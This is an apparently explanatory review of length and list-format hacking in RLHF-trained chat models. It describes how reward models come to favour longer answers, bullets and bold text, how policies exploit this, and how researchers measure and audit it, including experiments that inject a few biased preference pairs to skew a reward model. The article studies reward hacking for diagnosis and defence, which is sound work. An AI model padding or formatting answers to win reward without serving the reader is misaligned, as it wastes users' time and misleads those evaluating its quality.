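# Length and list-format hacking in RLHF-trained language models: finding, measuring and controlling it

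## How training on preferences comes to reward length and lists

Length and format hacking occurs when a language model writes longer answers or adds lists, headings and bold text because these features raise the score that training maximises, whether or not they improve the answer. It is common in chat and summarisation models. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People, or another language model in their place, compare pairs of answers. Developers train a separate model on those comparisons to score any answer, then train the chat model further to produce answers that score well.

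Suppose a user asks how to hard-boil an egg. One answer is "Put the egg in boiling water and leave it there for ten minutes." A second answer restates the question, splits the same instruction into three bullet points under a bold heading, and ends by repeating that ten minutes is the right time. The user learns nothing more from the second answer, but the scoring model gives it 1.0 and the first 0.2. Training on such scores will make the chat model write more answers like the second.

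*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a messier, real example from a question-answering model. Asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the model gave a single sentence about muscle memory before RLHF and seven sentences afterwards. The longer answer opens by crediting muscle control and brings in discomfort, the fear of falling, personal choice and medical conditions, but concludes that the reason is mostly choice and comfort.

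### From comparisons to a score

Developers begin with a language model that they have fine-tuned on example answers, called a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used human judgements on web questions, upvotes on Stack Exchange, and dialogue pairs that a language model produced under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. Each pair records which answer was preferred but not why, so a rater who chooses an answer for its accuracy produces the same data as one who chooses it because it looks thorough.

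A reward model learns from these pairs to give any single answer a number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It makes the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The rewards of the two egg answers differ by 0.8, so the formula gives the bulleted one a 69% chance of winning. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that only differences count, because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 1.0 therefore gives no information about an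 answer's quality unless it is compared with the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

Any property that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones helps the reward model fit its data. Length and bold text are easy to detect, whereas checking a cooking time for eggs requires knowledge of eggs. If longer answers win somewhat more often than they lose, a reward model can improve its predictions by raising the score a little for length, and it will still do so when the extra words are padding.

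### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that developers now train to score well. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

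where the KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the SFT model's, and λ sets the price of moving.

This KL penalty guards against text that no longer resembles ordinary writing. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on training a model to summarise Reddit posts, reports that as the penalty weakens, human raters eventually find that more optimisation makes the summaries worse. One of the over-optimised summaries begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". An SFT model would almost never write that sentence, so even a moderate penalty would greatly reduce its reward.

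Bulleted lists incur a smaller KL penalty by comparison, because the SFT model already writes them now and then. The policy that maximises the objective above multiplies the SFT model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the SFT model uses lists in 8% of its answers, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the score of any list, with everything else equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 is a preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. With λ at 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the share of lists rises from 8% to 51%. With λ three times as high, it still doubles, to 17%. Real training stops short of the exact maximum, and reward scales differ between models, but the example shows how a slight preference in the reward model can make lists much more common in the policy's answers.

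Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty weight λ from 0.04 to 0.12, with uneven results. On web questions, the average answer after PPO fell from 230 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 120, compared with 100 for the SFT model. On technical questions it fell only from 257 to 250, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and in dialogue it did not fall at all. With larger values, training did not converge. The general reason, according to Eisenstein and colleagues, is that the penalty limits how far the policy can go to exploit an error in the reward model but does not correct it. The penalty also penalizes useful changes as much as useless ones, since its size depends only on distance from the SFT model.

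Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities define an implied reward, $\beta \log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x))$, which is used in the same Bradley-Terry formula; β has the same role as λ. The policy can therefore learn any feature that correlates with winning directly from the pairs. When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their three datasets, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on web questions, from 203 to 248 on technical ones and from 59 to 68 in dialogue. Developers also combine DPO with a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers per prompt from the model in training, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and the worst as the pair.

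Best-of-n needs no further training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ on the resulting KL divergence, or 1.84 for n = 16. Format can still change a lot within this small divergence. If 8% of samples contain a list, a batch of 16 contains at least one list 74% of the time, and a reward model that consistently scores lists much higher will select an answer with a list.

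OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes training its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, each with its own weight. If any of these signals favors longer answers, the policy can learn that bias, in proportion to the signal's weight.

### Bias in the scorer, hacking in the policy

Length bias is a scorer's preference for longer or shorter answers when quality is held fixed. The scorer may be a reward model, a human rater or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. Format bias is a scorer's preference for lists, bold text, headers or emoji when content is held fixed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and bold text by counting pairs of asterisks. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists verbosity,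 a preference for needless detail or repetition, separately from length, which is useful because an answer can be long without repeating itself.

The direction of the length bias varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a recent open reward model, picked the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was the concise one and 71.0% when it was the verbose one. An older model built on DeBERTa showed the reverse bias, picking the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one and 83.7% when it was the verbose one.

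Hacking is the policy's use of a scorer's bias to gain reward without a matching gain in quality. Some theorists reserve the term for cases where true performance falls as the measured reward is optimised, a formal definition cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The looser definition is more practical for length and formatting, because padding often wastes the reader's time without making the answer less accurate.

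Length and formatting need separate measurements because a model can learn one without the other, even when the preference data favours both. *BA-DPO* (2026) examined MultiPref, a set of human preference judgements that favoured markdown and greater length almost equally, at odds of about 2.7 to 1 for each. (These are raw odds, so some of the preference may reflect better content.) DPO on these judgements added 96 tokens to the average answer but changed the rate of markdown by less than the variation between training runs. Formatting can also increase when the labels show no preference for it. Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, but in roughly half of the outputs after RLHF.

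### When the longer answer is better

Length and lists often improve an answer, which complicates every measurement of the problem. Another sample question from Singhal and colleagues is which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model gave a short, wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails, then added several sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand. The longer answer deserves its higher score because it is correct, but most of its length is irrelevant to that.

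OpenAI also noted in 2020, when discussing its summaries, that people trade conciseness against coverage and that the right length depends on what the summary is for. Similarly, a numbered list may be the best form for a recipe but a poor one for an argument whose steps depend on each other.

Controlled comparisons can show that a scorer prefers a format when the content is the same, but not whether the format helps readers. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a given format, removed it, and asked several scorers to choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Better information cannot explain this preference, but easier reading could. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the mark of an unbiased scorer. This baseline is right only if layout has no value. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which also looks at human choices, reports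 that scoring models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Across all the biases it tested, including jargon and vagueness, the models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. They agreed with the majority in the rest, but this does not prove that the feature helped, since human raters have length and format biases of their own.

### A working test for a hack

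A rise in length or formatting counts as a hack when the score rises with the feature, quality does not rise in comparisons between answers of equal length or versions with equal content, and the feature becomes far more common in the policy's output than in the preference data.

Each finding is weak evidence by itself. A score that rises with length may reflect completeness. A jump in the frequency of lists from 8% to about half shows that training amplified their use, but finding out whether readers gained requires comparing the same answers with and without the list. The judge of quality must also be free of the bias under investigation. Singhal and colleagues relied mainly on other measures for this reason, noting that the simulated raters they used to compute win rates (the share of comparisons that a model wins) may favour length. Researchers should also compare the frequency of lists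 with that of the SFT model, not just the preference data, because the preference pairs often come from other models that use lists at different rates.

Many results are partly a hack and partly a real improvement. Human raters preferred the summaries of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% of the time after controlling for length. Length explained some of the model's advantage, but raters still preferred its summaries at equal length.

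### From side effect to research subject

In 2020, OpenAI reported that its labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models "converged to the longest allowable length". When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it said that the model was "often excessively verbose" and attributed this to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred answers that looked more comprehensive. By 2023, several research groups had seen outputs lengthen under RLHF, but according to Singhal and colleagues they largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. Singhal's group traced most of it to the reward models instead. The following year, Zhang and colleagues extended the inquiry to lists, bold text, links and emoji.

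The problem persists with newer models and algorithms. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The model's average answer on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

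## The shortcuts to look for

A reward model can overvalue many surface features besides length, and a policy can learn to produce any of them. Wang and colleagues classify verbosity, formatting tricks and inflated politeness as feature-level exploitation, the use of traits that correlate with high scores and are easier to produce than better reasoning. A short program can count most of these features. The counts show which features changed during training and so need a closer test, but not whether a feature helped the reader.

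### Five changes in three tasks

Eisenstein and colleagues read the outputs of their trained policies, picked out five features that had shifted far from the SFT model's outputs, and tracked each one over the course of RLHF. They trained policies for three tasks: answering as a helpful assistant, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

In the assistant task, the policy often answered in lists. Asked whether tomatoes need much water, such a policy might reply "1. Water regularly. 2. Check the soil. 3. Avoid overwatering." Eisenstein and colleagues detected lists with a regular expression (a search pattern for text) and found them in 8% of the preference data but about half of outputs. An auditor who compared only preferred with rejected answers would have had no warning of this. The paper does not include the pattern, and a stricter or looser one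 would give different percentages, so a team that repeats the test should use one pattern throughout.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length, measured in characters, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. These longer summaries also contained more text copied from the posts. If a post includes the sentence "my landlord kept my deposit after I moved out in March", copying puts that whole sentence in the summary, while a better summary might be "Landlord won't return deposit."

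The evidence for copying is weaker than the evidence for length. The paper's text describes the measure as the longest common subsequence of post and summary, while a figure caption calls it the longest common substring, which, unlike a subsequence, can't skip letters of the source. Any long English summary shares a long subsequence with its source, so if the paper measured subsequences, the measure could have doubled just because the summaries doubled in length. A safer measure is the longest run of consecutive source words that appears in the summary, reported next to the summary's length.

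News summaries, by contrast, quickly became shorter during training, and the share of tokens that were numbers also fell. This happened with every reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues tried on the task. The reward came from a model trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, and it was high when the article supported the summary. If the summary says "A fire destroyed 14 homes in Leeds on Tuesday", the policy could get the number, the place or the day wrong. "A fire destroyed homes" is safer but tells the reader less.

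Whether answers get longer or shorter therefore depends on the reward. A monitor that flags only longer answers would have missed the news summaries, and a fall in average length after a change of reward may be a new shortcut rather than a fix for the old one.

### Why five reward models together did not prevent this

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a defence called an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model on the same preference data to turn it into a reward model.

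The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, but they often disagreed on new outputs. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose different winners more than half the time. An ensemble can use such disagreement to make better choices. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining.

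The five changes still appeared under the ensemble. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, but not errors that most of them share. Suppose one of five reward models wrongly gives an off-topic answer 2.0 and the other four give it −0.5. The mean is 0, so the answer loses its advantage. But if three of the five add 0.2 for any list and the other two add nothing, the mean bonus is 0.12. In the formula for the reward-maximising policy, with λ at 0.05 as in the assistant runs, that bonus raises the share of answers with lists from 8% to 49%. The real result was similar, with lists reaching about half of outputs under three of the five individual reward models and under the ensemble.

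A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation of the five scores from their mean, which penalises answers whose scores vary more. It does not correct an error that all five members share equally. Eisenstein and colleagues show one such case, in which every member gave a good score to a wordy reply that does not answer the user.

They attribute the shared errors to distance from the data. Near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, members of an ensemble disagree when they are uncertain. Training pushes the policy's outputs far from that boundary, into regions where no member was trained on examples and all of them extrapolate the same way. If the labels slightly favour longer summaries, five models can all learn to score longer summaries higher without learning the length at which summaries stop improving.

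The same weakness affects evaluation, so an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model is a poor check on it. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on that data revealed less hacking in these policies than evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model prompted to judge the answers without having been trained on the data.

### Padding, restatement and stock phrases

A word count does not distinguish padding from content. If a user asks which bus goes to the station, a padded answer might be: "You would like to know which bus goes to the station. Buses are a convenient way to travel. The number 12 goes to the station. In summary, take the number 12." Only the third sentence is needed. The first restates the question, the second is filler, and the last repeats the answer.

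Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, get round the problem by using only prompts that have a short sufficient answer. Their benchmark, YapBench, pairs each of 304 prompts with a minimal answer and counts the excess:

$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

where L is the length of the model's answer and B that of the minimal one, both in characters. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer is "0". A reply that adds Fahrenheit, atmospheric pressure and the effect of impurities runs to 147 characters and scores 146.

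The method does not work for open questions, because they have no agreed minimal answer. In answers to those questions, restatement is easier to count than filler. A program can compute what share of the first sentence's words come from the prompt, and what share of the last paragraph's words have already occurred in the answer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also counts summary markers such as "overall" and "in conclusion". Repetition lowers the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, but so does length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) therefore also averages the ratio over a moving window of 50 words. This average hardly depends on length, but it misses a conclusion that repeats something from 300 words earlier.

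Stock openings are phrases such as "Great question!" or "Absolutely, I'd be happy to help with that." Zhang and colleagues call an opening like "Sure, here are five countries" an affirmative pattern. It is one of their seven format features, along with length, lists, bold text, exclamation marks, links and emoji. The obvious way to count stock openings is to compare the first words of each answer with a list of known phrases.

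Such a list of phrases needs regular updating. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, sampled at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts. Of the 25 features they measured, stock openings and closings distinguished the models most clearly, because a model tends to repeat its own and rarely shares another's. Among 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026, the differences in openings grew by 85% and those in closings by 169%. A list collected from one model will therefore miss most of the next model's phrases. Counting the most common first three words in a sample of outputs finds new phrases without a list.

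A stock phrase in a finished model's output is also weak evidence of reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training stages. Many of each model's distinctive habits became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and later stages strengthened some and weakened others. The evidence that preference training produces padding is stronger, because responses so often get longer at that stage, but few experiments separate useful added length from filler.

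### Bold text, headers and emoji

Chat models format text in markdown, which marks layout with plain characters, so simple patterns can find it. For example, `The capital of **Peru** is **Lima**.` contains two pieces of bold text. A header is a line such as `## Capital of Peru`, which helps readers find a section of a long guide but makes no sense above a one-word answer. Exclamation marks and emoji often appear together, as in "Great choice! Pasta is so easy! 🍝 Let's get cooking! 🎉".

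The table gives a count for each shortcut. The header and bold patterns come from Zilinskas and colleagues. The list patterns follow theirs but match only at the start of a line, so a dash in the middle of a sentence does not count as a bullet.

| Shortcut | What to count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Words, characters or tokens in the visible answer | Summaries, question answering, chat |
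| Answers that are too short | The same, plus the share of tokens that are numbers | Summaries trained for factual consistency |
| Copying | Longest run of consecutive source words | Summaries trained for quality |
| Lists | Lines matching `^\s*[-*+]\s` or `^\s*\d+\.\s` | Chat |
| Bold text | Matches of `\*\*[^*]+\*\*` | Chat |
| Headers | Lines matching `^#{1,6}\s` | Chat |
| Emoji, exclamation marks | Characters in the Unicode emoji ranges; `!` | Chat |
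| Padding | Characters beyond a minimal answer | Short factual and coding questions |
| Restatement | Words shared with the prompt or with earlier paragraphs | Chat |
| Stock openings | Most common first words across many answers | Chat |

The text needs cleaning before anything is counted. Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, and Zilinskas and colleagues remove that text to count only what the user saw. Code blocks should also be removed, because a Python comment begins with the same `#` as a header, and many programming languages use `!` as an operator. A line of prose that starts with "1984." will still be counted as a list item, so it helps to read a few dozen matches.

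Each formatting feature should have two measures, the share of answers that contain it and the number of instances per hundred words. If a model bolds text at the same rate but writes answers twice as long, each answer will contain twice as much bold text, and only the count per hundred words corrects for this. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* similarly records bold text, lists and headers both as totals and per token.

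A general similarity score cannot replace these counts. Developers often compare texts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity between two answers correlated only weakly with similarity in list use (0.14) and length (0.08), and had almost no correlation with similarity in header use. A policy could therefore switch from paragraphs to bullets with little change in the embeddings of its answers.

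Evidence that preference training amplifies formatting is strongest for lists and bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained an open chat model, Llama 3 8B, by DPO with four different reward models. The shares of answers with lists and with bold text rose every time, even with the one reward model trained on data without any lists or bold text. They had deliberately biased the other three towards formatting. Methods that score new outputs during training amplified formatting further. After the first of three rounds, on 20,000 pairs, a policy trained this way formatted about as heavily as one trained on 60,000 pairs fixed in advance.

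Zhang and colleagues measured how scorers react to emoji, exclamation marks, links and stock openings, but did not track a policy's use of them through training. It is reasonable to infer from the results for lists and bold text that a policy would learn these features too. The evidence for headers is stronger than for these features but weaker than for lists and bold text. Qiu and colleagues found that the difference in header use between their two models widened after supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the later stages affect header use, but not that a reward favoured headers.

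### Measurements in released chat models

YapBench compares 76 released models, the latest from December 2025. It has three kinds of prompt: ambiguous input, such as a bare "42", where the model should ask what the user wants; factual questions with a one-word answer; and requests for a single line of code. The figures are median excess characters.

| Model | Ambiguous input | Factual question | One line of code |
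|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |

The least wordy model overall was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family as the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI had called too verbose. The other models do not rank in order of age or ability. Across the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones were slightly wordier, but date accounts for only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21). The two GLM models, from one developer, differ by a factor of about twenty on the combined index, so a developer can evidently change how wordy its models are between versions.

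Verbosity also depends on the type of request. Of all 76 models, GPT-5 came closest to a bare answer on factual questions, but it added hundreds of characters on ambiguous ones. Testing a model on one kind of prompt can miss the problem. A single reply can also combine several of these shortcuts, as DeepSeek V3.2's did when the question was who discovered penicillin. The reply opened with praise for the question and named Alexander Fleming, then described the mouldy dish, the drug's wartime development and the Nobel Prize, and ended with a summary that named Fleming again.

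Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, reasoning that almost any chat model can handle such easy prompts. They also sent the prompts without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product usually adds and that may ask for brevity. Some users might welcome the extra text, such as a beginner who asks for a shell command and gets a sentence explaining it. Most importantly, the scores describe finished models, so they do not separate the effect of a reward from that of the example answers in supervised fine-tuning.

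YapBench excludes markdown characters from its length counts, so it doesn't measure formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counted six markdown elements in answers from commercial and open chat models. The models differed clearly in their use of bold text, headers, numbered lists and bullets, but less in italics. In data from Qiu and colleagues, two answers to the same prompt differed in whether they used headers about 8% of the time if they came from the same model and 40% if they came from different models. Random pairs drawn across all prompts and models differed 51% of the time, which implies that about half of all answers had headers, even though the researchers had removed formatting requests from the prompts. Many of the prompts were open-ended, and headers may have suited some of the answers.

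Heavy formatting and wordiness do not always go together. Zilinskas and colleagues studied votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare chat models, and named Mistral Large and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the heavy formatters. On YapBench, Mistral Large was one of the wordier models, ranking 63rd of 76, while gpt-oss-120b ranked 38th.

The most familiar complaint is that chat models answer casual questions with bullets and bold headings nobody asked for. The evidence for this is largely anecdotal. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports it as a common observation on developer forums. It also argues that the same habit produces frequent em dashes and colons when a user forbids markdown, but counting dashes in finished models cannot settle that hypothesis about cause. The complaint about bullets would be easy to check by running the list and header patterns over answers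 to questions that need one sentence, such as YapBench's factual prompts, and comparing the result with the SFT model's answers to the same questions.

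## Auditing the preference data

To find where a model learned these habits, a developer can start with the preference pairs, which can be examined before training anything. The developer first checks how often the longer answer wins, then looks at formatting, and finally alters the pairs to see whether the reward model changes.

### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest test is to guess that the longer answer in each pair is preferred, and count how often the guess is right. If length were unrelated to the labels, the guess would be right half the time. Singhal and colleagues ran this test on the three datasets they used for their reward models and PPO runs. Their models all started from Llama-7B, an open language model from 2023 that is now dated, but the test works on any set of preference pairs.

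| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Longer answer preferred | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web questions) | Human raters | 19,600 | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Instructions to the model that wrote the answers | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

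The last column is an average over sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

These imbalances look small, but the reward models' advantage over guessing is also small. On web questions, the reward model's accuracy is 11.5 points above chance, while a rule that only compares token counts is 5.7 points above chance. On the other two datasets, the rule also achieves a little under half of the reward model's gain. The reward model may get the same pairs right by using better criteria, but its accuracy is consistent with a strong reliance on length.

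Detecting an effect this small takes a large sample. With 19,600 pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so 55.7% is not luck. With 200 pairs it is 3.5 points, and an auditor could easily miss the same imbalance. Biases can also cancel out in the overall figure. If longer answers win 60% of the time on coding questions and 40% on casual ones, an equal mix gives 50%. The test is therefore worth repeating for each type of prompt and each type of labeller.

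Labels that often favour the longer response are not necessarily wrong. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents written by a language model and chose the longer one about two-thirds of the time. In 99.3% of those pairs, the longer document was the one the model had been told to write to a higher standard.

### Why a small imbalance can produce a strong bias

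A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in reward between answers to the same web question. A much smaller imbalance in the labels can produce this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55.7% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a reward bonus of only 0.23, but that can still decide most rankings if the reward model has learned little else. Singhal and colleagues found roughly this when they followed the training.

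They trained each reward model for several passes over the data. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the difference over all passes except the first, which they considered too noisy. A large positive average means the reward model scored the preferred answer much higher, and a large negative one means it scored the rejected answer much higher. An average near zero means it hardly distinguished the two.

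Most pairs had an average near zero. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by this average and calculated longer-answer accuracy within each group. Accuracy rose almost in proportion to the average. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the reward model was confidently right, and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. In its confident errors, then, the reward model had usually scored the longer answer higher, against the label. The pattern was clearest on web questions, the dataset with the smallest overall imbalance.

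A small average preference for longer answers can coexist with a strong one among the pairs that most affect the reward model. Suppose only 10 of 100 pairs are easy for a reward model to learn, and the longer answer wins 9 of those 10. If the longer answer also wins 47 of the other 90, it wins 56% of all pairs, but 90% of the pairs from which the reward model mainly learns.

Length is probably an easy feature to learn. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), for example, assumes in its experiments that length is simple to learn and that features that depend on meaning are hardest. Inconsistent labels make the other pairs even harder to learn. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each annotator had a stable preference and recorded it correctly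 with a fixed probability, that probability would be 80%. The sample is small, and the study was about how assistants use their memory of a user, but no reward model can closely fit labels this inconsistent by learning about quality.

Easy pairs may explain some of the length bias, but they cannot be its only source. Once a reward model scores by length, sorting pairs by its confidence will also tend to sort them by length, whatever caused the bias. Singhal and colleagues also trained new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on technical questions but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on web questions. In dialogue, most of the correlation remained even after they balanced the data by length.

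### Counting formats by type of labeller

A preference for a formatting feature, such as bullets, can be measured only on pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which several widely used open reward models were trained. When only one answer was structured, for example as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon.

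Some datasets contain few pairs that differ in format. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring traits in feedback data, found a difference in bold or italic text in 60% of pairs from public chat arenas, 31% of those in MultiPref and 2% of those in PRISM, whose conversations lean towards values and controversial topics. An audit of PRISM could therefore provide little evidence about preferences for bold text. Lists also tend to make answers longer, so an auditor should repeat the count on pairs of similar length before attributing a preference to the format.

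A fixed list of formats will miss features that nobody thought to count. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds descriptive features automatically and fits a linear model that predicts preferences from 50 of them. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data, having clear, distinct sections received one of the largest weights. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies, being longer and more detailed was among the strongest features.

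Zhang and colleagues compared datasets by who labelled them. They counted words and calculated the share of answers with each format, separately for preferred and rejected answers. The table gives their figures for length and exclamation marks.

| Dataset | Labeller | Average words, preferred / rejected | Extra length of preferred answers | Answers with exclamation marks, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
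| LMSYS-Arena | Human users | 192 / 160 | 20% | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 36% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 13% | 22.5% / 24.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that humans and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, and that GPT-4 usually favours them more strongly. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but humans did not.

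The table only partly supports the comparison. The length gap is largest in AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labelled, but UltraFeedback, also labelled by GPT-4, has a smaller gap than the human votes. The gap in exclamation marks is largest among human voters, and UltraFeedback's preferred answers contain fewer exclamation marks than its rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback is less biased because its labels are based on the average of GPT-4's scores for each answer's instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

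The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. AlpacaEval always pairs a model's answer with one from GPT-4, so part of the 36% could come from stronger models writing longer answers. To isolate the labeller's effect, a team would need people and an AI judge to label the same pairs.

### Adding biased pairs on purpose

Counts can show that lists correlate with preference, but not that training on the pairs makes a reward model favour lists. To test this, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clear differences in score and deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added pairs containing an answer with the format and a copy without it, always marking the formatted version as preferred. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the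 format.

| Biased pairs added | List version preferred | Bold version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | — |

Adding list-favouring pairs amounting to 0.7% of the preference data raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Most of this change came with the first 0.14%, at most about 100 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is around 3 points, so the initial jump is clear, but the differences between the later rows for lists could be due to chance.

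These pairs are an unusually strong training signal because the two answers have the same content and the label always favours the format, so nothing else predicts the label. In ordinary data, a bulleted answer also differs from its rival in substance, and it sometimes loses. The experiment therefore shows how few consistent examples are enough to bias a reward model, but it does not measure the effect of a natural imbalance such as the 65.5% in the Skywork data. It is still a reason to look for small, uniform subsets, because a supplier's batch that makes up 1% of the data and always favours lists will barely change the overall count.

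The row for bold text also shows that auditing the preference data may not be enough to remove a bias. Even when trained without any examples of bold text, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. This is only about two standard errors above chance, but Zhang and colleagues regard it as a remaining bias. They built the reward model on a Llama model that already used bold text heavily in its own answers, which may explain the bias.

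### From altered pairs to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train policies. Formatting increased with all four reward models under offline DPO, in which the reward model ranks the starting model's answers once, before training. The mix of bold text and lists depended on the pairs they had added. For example, a policy trained with a reward model biased towards bold text used more bold text than one trained with the unaltered reward model.

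The comparison of algorithms switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only and formatted its answers much less. It used the reward model trained on both list-favouring and bold-favouring pairs. Offline DPO trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and generated new answers from the latest policy in each. PPO also used the reward model to score the policy's current answers. Iterative DPO and PPO, the two online methods, both increased formatting more than offline DPO did.

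If 8% of a model's answers contain a list, about 34% of sets of five answers will include both answers with a list and answers without one. If the share rises to 30%, about 83% of sets will include both. Because iterative DPO samples new answers as the policy changes, it therefore gets more and more pairs from which the policy can learn to use lists, whereas the offline pairs keep the proportions of the starting model.

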